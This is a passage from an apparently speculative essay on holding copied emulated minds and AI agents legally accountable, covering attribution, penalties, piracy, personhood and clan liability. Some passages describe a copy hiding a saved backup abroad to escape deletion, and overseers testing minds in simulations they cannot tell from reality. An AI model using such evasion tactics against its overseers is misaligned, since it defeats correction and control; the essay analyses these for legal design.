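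Arbel and his co-authors distinguish "thin" identification, which links an act to the human behind it, from "thick" identification, which picks out a lasting agent that has stable goals and could respond to a penalty. Thick identification might be easier with emulations, because all the copies of one person start with the same goals, whereas a mixed group of AI models may not. But as the copies' values drifted, a court would have to decide when one had changed enough to count as a separate offender.

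### Penalties that a copy would mind

Catching the right copy may not be enough, because she could have left a saved state abroad before committing the crime. By djbinder's figures, her file would take up about 3.5 petabytes, or 175 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. The disks would fit in a small storeroom, and a stored mind needs no processors. An accomplice could restart her years later. Running her in secret would be much harder, because it would take about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

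The subjective length of a prison sentence would also depend on the speed at which the inmate was run. A ten-year sentence would last a thousand subjective years for an inmate running at 100 times human speed, while a paused inmate would experience none of it. Hanson thinks emulations' legal systems might use prison less if they became more efficient.

Deletion would mean little to a member of a superorganism, who has already agreed to it. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, quotes Hanson as saying that erasing every copy of a trained emulation might be a great loss, but erasing a copy that is a few hours old would usually be a small one. A court could threaten to erase every copy, but it would first have to find the backups.

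Confiscation looks more promising. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents need money, energy and especially computing power whatever their goals are, so the threat of losing these gives them a reason to obey. The same should be true of a superorganism. A lineage that wanted to produce as much music as possible could not make as much if a court took its computers, even if no member minded being deleted.

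Short-lived copies have a known final round, which rules out cooperation in the repeated game. Shortly before an accountant is due to be deleted, she has no future wages to lose. She also has no time to spend stolen money, so if she is selfish, the crime most likely to tempt her is escape. If she cares about her lineage, she might send it the stolen money, and only a penalty on the lineage would discourage her.

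### Cooperation when blame is uncertain

The repeated prisoner's dilemma can show how much uncertainty about who is to blame matters. The calculation below applies standard game theory to copied minds and does not come from the literature on emulation.

Let q be the probability that the other parties trace a breach to the side that committed it. If they trace it, they defect for ever. If they don't, cooperation continues as before. A single breach gains the cheat T − R in the current round. With probability q, it also costs the cheat R − P in every later round, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as cheating when

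T − R ≤ qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/((T − R) + q(R − P)).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5 when q is 1, as in the basic game, and 0.8 when q is 0.25.

Wrongful punishment also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a side that keeps its word is wrongly punished with probability f in each round, the threshold with these payoffs rises to 1/(1 + q − 2f).

| Chance of tracing a breach | Threshold for δ with no wrongful blame | Threshold with a 5% chance of wrongful blame each round |
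|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.91 | no δ below 1 is enough |

Wrongful blame counts twice in the formula. It narrows the difference in risk between cheating and honesty, and it makes honesty less rewarding because an honest side may still lose the benefits of cooperation.

Investigators would have to trace a larger share of breaches to deter faster minds. The emulated ruler in the earlier example had a δ of 0.95 at human speed and 0.77 at five times human speed. If no one were wrongly blamed, investigators would have to trace just over 5% of breaches to deter her at human speed and nearly 30% at five times human speed.

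Harsher penalties could make up for poor tracing. When q is 0.25, the threshold returns to 0.5 if punishment lowers the cheat's payoff by 8 per round instead of 2. The cheat would then receive −5, far worse than the payoff from ordinary mutual defection. Imposing such a penalty might require a blockade, and with poor tracing the other parties would sometimes blockade the wrong country.

### The same mind in several countries

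*Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), an essay from the Indian think tank ORF, warns that accountability and attribution become doubtful when identical minds are available in many computing environments. It adds that such minds could speed up decisions in military or government systems and raise the risk of escalation. The essay does not explain how attribution between states would fail, but an example is easy to construct.

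Investigators often connect a cyberattack with its source through the attackers' tools and programming habits. If a laboratory published the emulation of a skilled hacker and five governments ran copies of her, investigators could use those clues to identify the hacker but not the government that had run her. If the victim retaliated against one of the five at random, the guilty government would face a 20% chance of retaliation. That would be enough to deter it in the earlier example, where an attacker gained 10 from an attack and lost 100 if the victim retaliated. With twenty governments, the chance would fall to 5%, and the attack would be worthwhile. Even with five, the victim would hit an innocent country four times out of five, so it might well decide not to retaliate at all.

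Copies would also make it easier to frame somebody. North could steal the emulation file of one of South's officers and use a copy of her in an operation against a third country. Investigators there would recognise South's methods, and any copy they captured would be a copy of a real South officer.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses a similar situation in cyberwarfare. In the model, a defender receives an unreliable signal about which of several possible attackers struck, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. Missing an attack is better for deterrence than blaming the wrong party. Some apparent improvements in attribution weaken deterrence, such as detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or pursuing too much certainty. A defender that waits until it is almost sure will seldom retaliate, and attackers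 can anticipate this.

Baliga and colleagues also find that deterrence improves if the defender can commit to a retaliation strategy in advance, though committing to retaliate more after every signal is not always best. Letting rivals test copies of the officer in charge of retaliation might make such a commitment believable.

### Piracy of trained workers

Firms would have similar trouble enforcing licences. Shulman expected them to need a way to recover what they spent on improving emulated workers, since free copying would soon leave the developer with very little. Patents and copyright might help, but he thought the incentives for piracy would be larger than ever, because emulated labour would make up much more of a business's costs than software does today.

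Suppose a trained emulation costs $1 an hour to run and its developer charges a licence fee of 25 cents an hour. A firm that ran 10,000 copies around the clock could save about $22 million a year by not paying the fee. Pirating a $200-a-year program for each copy would save only $2 million. If the developer had a 5% chance of catching the firm in any year, the fine would have to exceed about $440 million to make pirating the emulation unprofitable, and the firm might not have that much.

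However, unlike a pirated program, a pirated worker can testify. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, since it could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. A stolen lawyer who talks to clients could ask one of them to call the police. The pirate could cut her off from outsiders, but she would then be useful only for work that needs no contact with them, such as writing code. Developers could also trace leaks by showing each customer's copies a different picture before saving them. If a pirated copy turned up, her memory of the picture would reveal which customer she came from.

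According to Shulman, a superorganism could limit copying among its own members without going to court. Suppose a group has 1.5 million copies, who each earn $2.50 an hour and pay $1 an hour for their computers, for a total profit of $2.25 million an hour. If each further million copies lowers the wage by $1, one extra copy earns its maker a profit of $1.50 an hour. It also lowers everybody else's wage by a millionth of a dollar, a loss of $1.50 an hour across the group. A selfish member would make the copy anyway. If they all did so, the group would reach 3 million copies and its profit would fall to zero. A member who cared only about the group's total profit would have no reason to make the extra copy, because it would add nothing to that total and any further copies would reduce it.

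Such restraint would not stop outside thieves, which is one reason *Shulman On Superorgs* argues that even these groups would need property rights. Loyalty might help a little, since a stolen member could refuse to work for the thief. Customers would object to the arrangement because they would be paying $2.50 for work that costs $1 to provide. The group would in effect be a cartel, but a competition authority would find no agreement to prosecute.

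### Who answers for a copy

Punishment also depends on a copy's legal status. In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) considers whether a copy would be property, a full legal person, or something in between, with some legal protection but not personhood, as livestock have. The owner of a copy that was property would presumably pay for any damage it did, while a copy that was a person could be held responsible itself. Muzyka expected courts to hear strong arguments for personhood, because anyone who could afford uploading could also afford a team of lawyers.

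Muzyka suggests that an original who is still alive might act as the copy's guardian for three to five years and approve most of its actions. The copy would then become an independent adult. Alternatively, the law could treat the copy from the start as the original's adult descendant, with a separate name and full responsibility for its own acts. Muzyka leaves criminal liability for a later article.

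If copies were treated as minors, victims could sue their guardians. But no guardian could approve the actions of a million copies, and a copy that lasted an hour would never reach adulthood. If every copy were instead treated as an independent adult, a dishonest firm could give its riskiest work to new copies who owned nothing, then delete them the same day, which would cancel any damages they owed.

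Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, observes that legal systems have extended personhood to non-humans for practical reasons, such as holding corporations accountable, or because of their moral worth. He thinks neither reason is yet sufficient for AI. An emulation that remembered a human life would have a stronger moral claim than most AI systems, but that claim would not help a court decide which of its copies to punish.

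Arbel and colleagues propose a practical form of personhood called the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate. The AI in charge could give its subordinates limited permissions, and would have good reason to delegate carefully, because any damages would come out of resources it needed for its own goals. Over time, badly run companies would lose their money and computing power and disappear.

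A lineage of emulations could use the same structure, and its company would remain liable after the copies responsible no longer existed. But a copy committing a theft would not attach the company's certificate to it. Companies might also move to lenient countries. Arbel and colleagues would respond by making registration a condition of access to computing power and American markets, but this would work only while the lineage needed them.

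### Why copies might be easier to hold to account

The resemblance between copies, which makes it hard to identify a culprit, also gives them a common reputation. When an emulated accountant commits fraud, customers learn something about everybody who started with the same character, whereas a human accountant's fraud is mainly evidence about that one person. If a clan had ten million members who each earned $10,000 a year, a scandal that cut their wages by 1% would cost the clan $1 billion a year. Even if the loss lasted only one year, a fraud that brought in $50 million would lose the clan money on average if the chance of exposure were above 5%.

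The member who committed the fraud might keep the $50 million and bear almost none of the loss, so the clan would have to police its own members. Hanson expects clans to share legal liability as well as finances. In the bank example, a court that could not tell which engineer was guilty could fine her clan, which would give her fellow copies a reason to watch her. In the repeated game, q for the clan would be close to 1 even if q for each copy were tiny.

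Ancient societies had similar rules, which allowed retaliation against a wrongdoer's clan at a time when clans owned property in common. These rules gave way to individual responsibility. Such rules could suit emulated clans that share their finances, but they would be harsh on a copy who had left her clan years earlier and lived on her own. They could also encourage cover-ups, because a clan that reported a member's crime would be fined. Courts could reduce the fine for clans that came forward.

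Clan liability does little to resolve the case of the five governments, because investigators already know whose mind carried out the attack and need to find out who ran the emulation.

Good records would help punishment and reputation work. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save archive copies at least every five subjective minutes, and he expects them to want reliable records of their copying. *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, suggests that courts could use a copy of a suspect from just before a crime to work out what the suspect knew and intended. An isolated copy of a police officer could also search a suspect's private files, report only whether it found a violation, and then end.

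Hanson also expects emulations to agree to be tested occasionally in simulations they cannot distinguish from real life. An emulation with an unusual chance to steal would then suspect a test, and he thinks this suspicion would make her especially loyal. If half of all such chances were tests, a thief would have at least a 50% chance of being caught each time, even if the police never solved a real theft.

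These methods require honest courts and record-keepers. *Rules* warns that clans may form political coalitions even more effectively than families do, so stronger legal safeguards would be needed to keep those coalitions from influencing legal decisions. It also warns that in a very competitive world, weak enforcement would favour successful cheats. If dishonest lineages began as 1% of the population and outgrew honest ones by 5% a month, they would be the majority in about eight years.

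When investigators cannot identify the copy, they may still be able to find the computer it ran on. A law could require the owners of large computers to record which minds they run, and fine them for every unlicensed copy. This would work whether or not the copies feared deletion. It would be easiest while an emulation needed 20,000 chips, because few organisations own that many, but the number of possible hosts would grow as hardware improved. The approach also assumes that owners control their machines, and Eckersley and Sandberg thought the safety of emulation largely depends on that control.

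Between states, the computer's owner may be the government that ordered the attack, and no court can make that government pay damages. Victims could instead hold every government responsible for attacks from computers on its territory, whichever copies carried them out. Each government would then have a reason to police its data centres. But an attacker could hijack computers in a country it disliked and let that country take the blame. It might be able to clear itself with its logs, if the intruder had not erased them and the country's accusers were willing to believe them.
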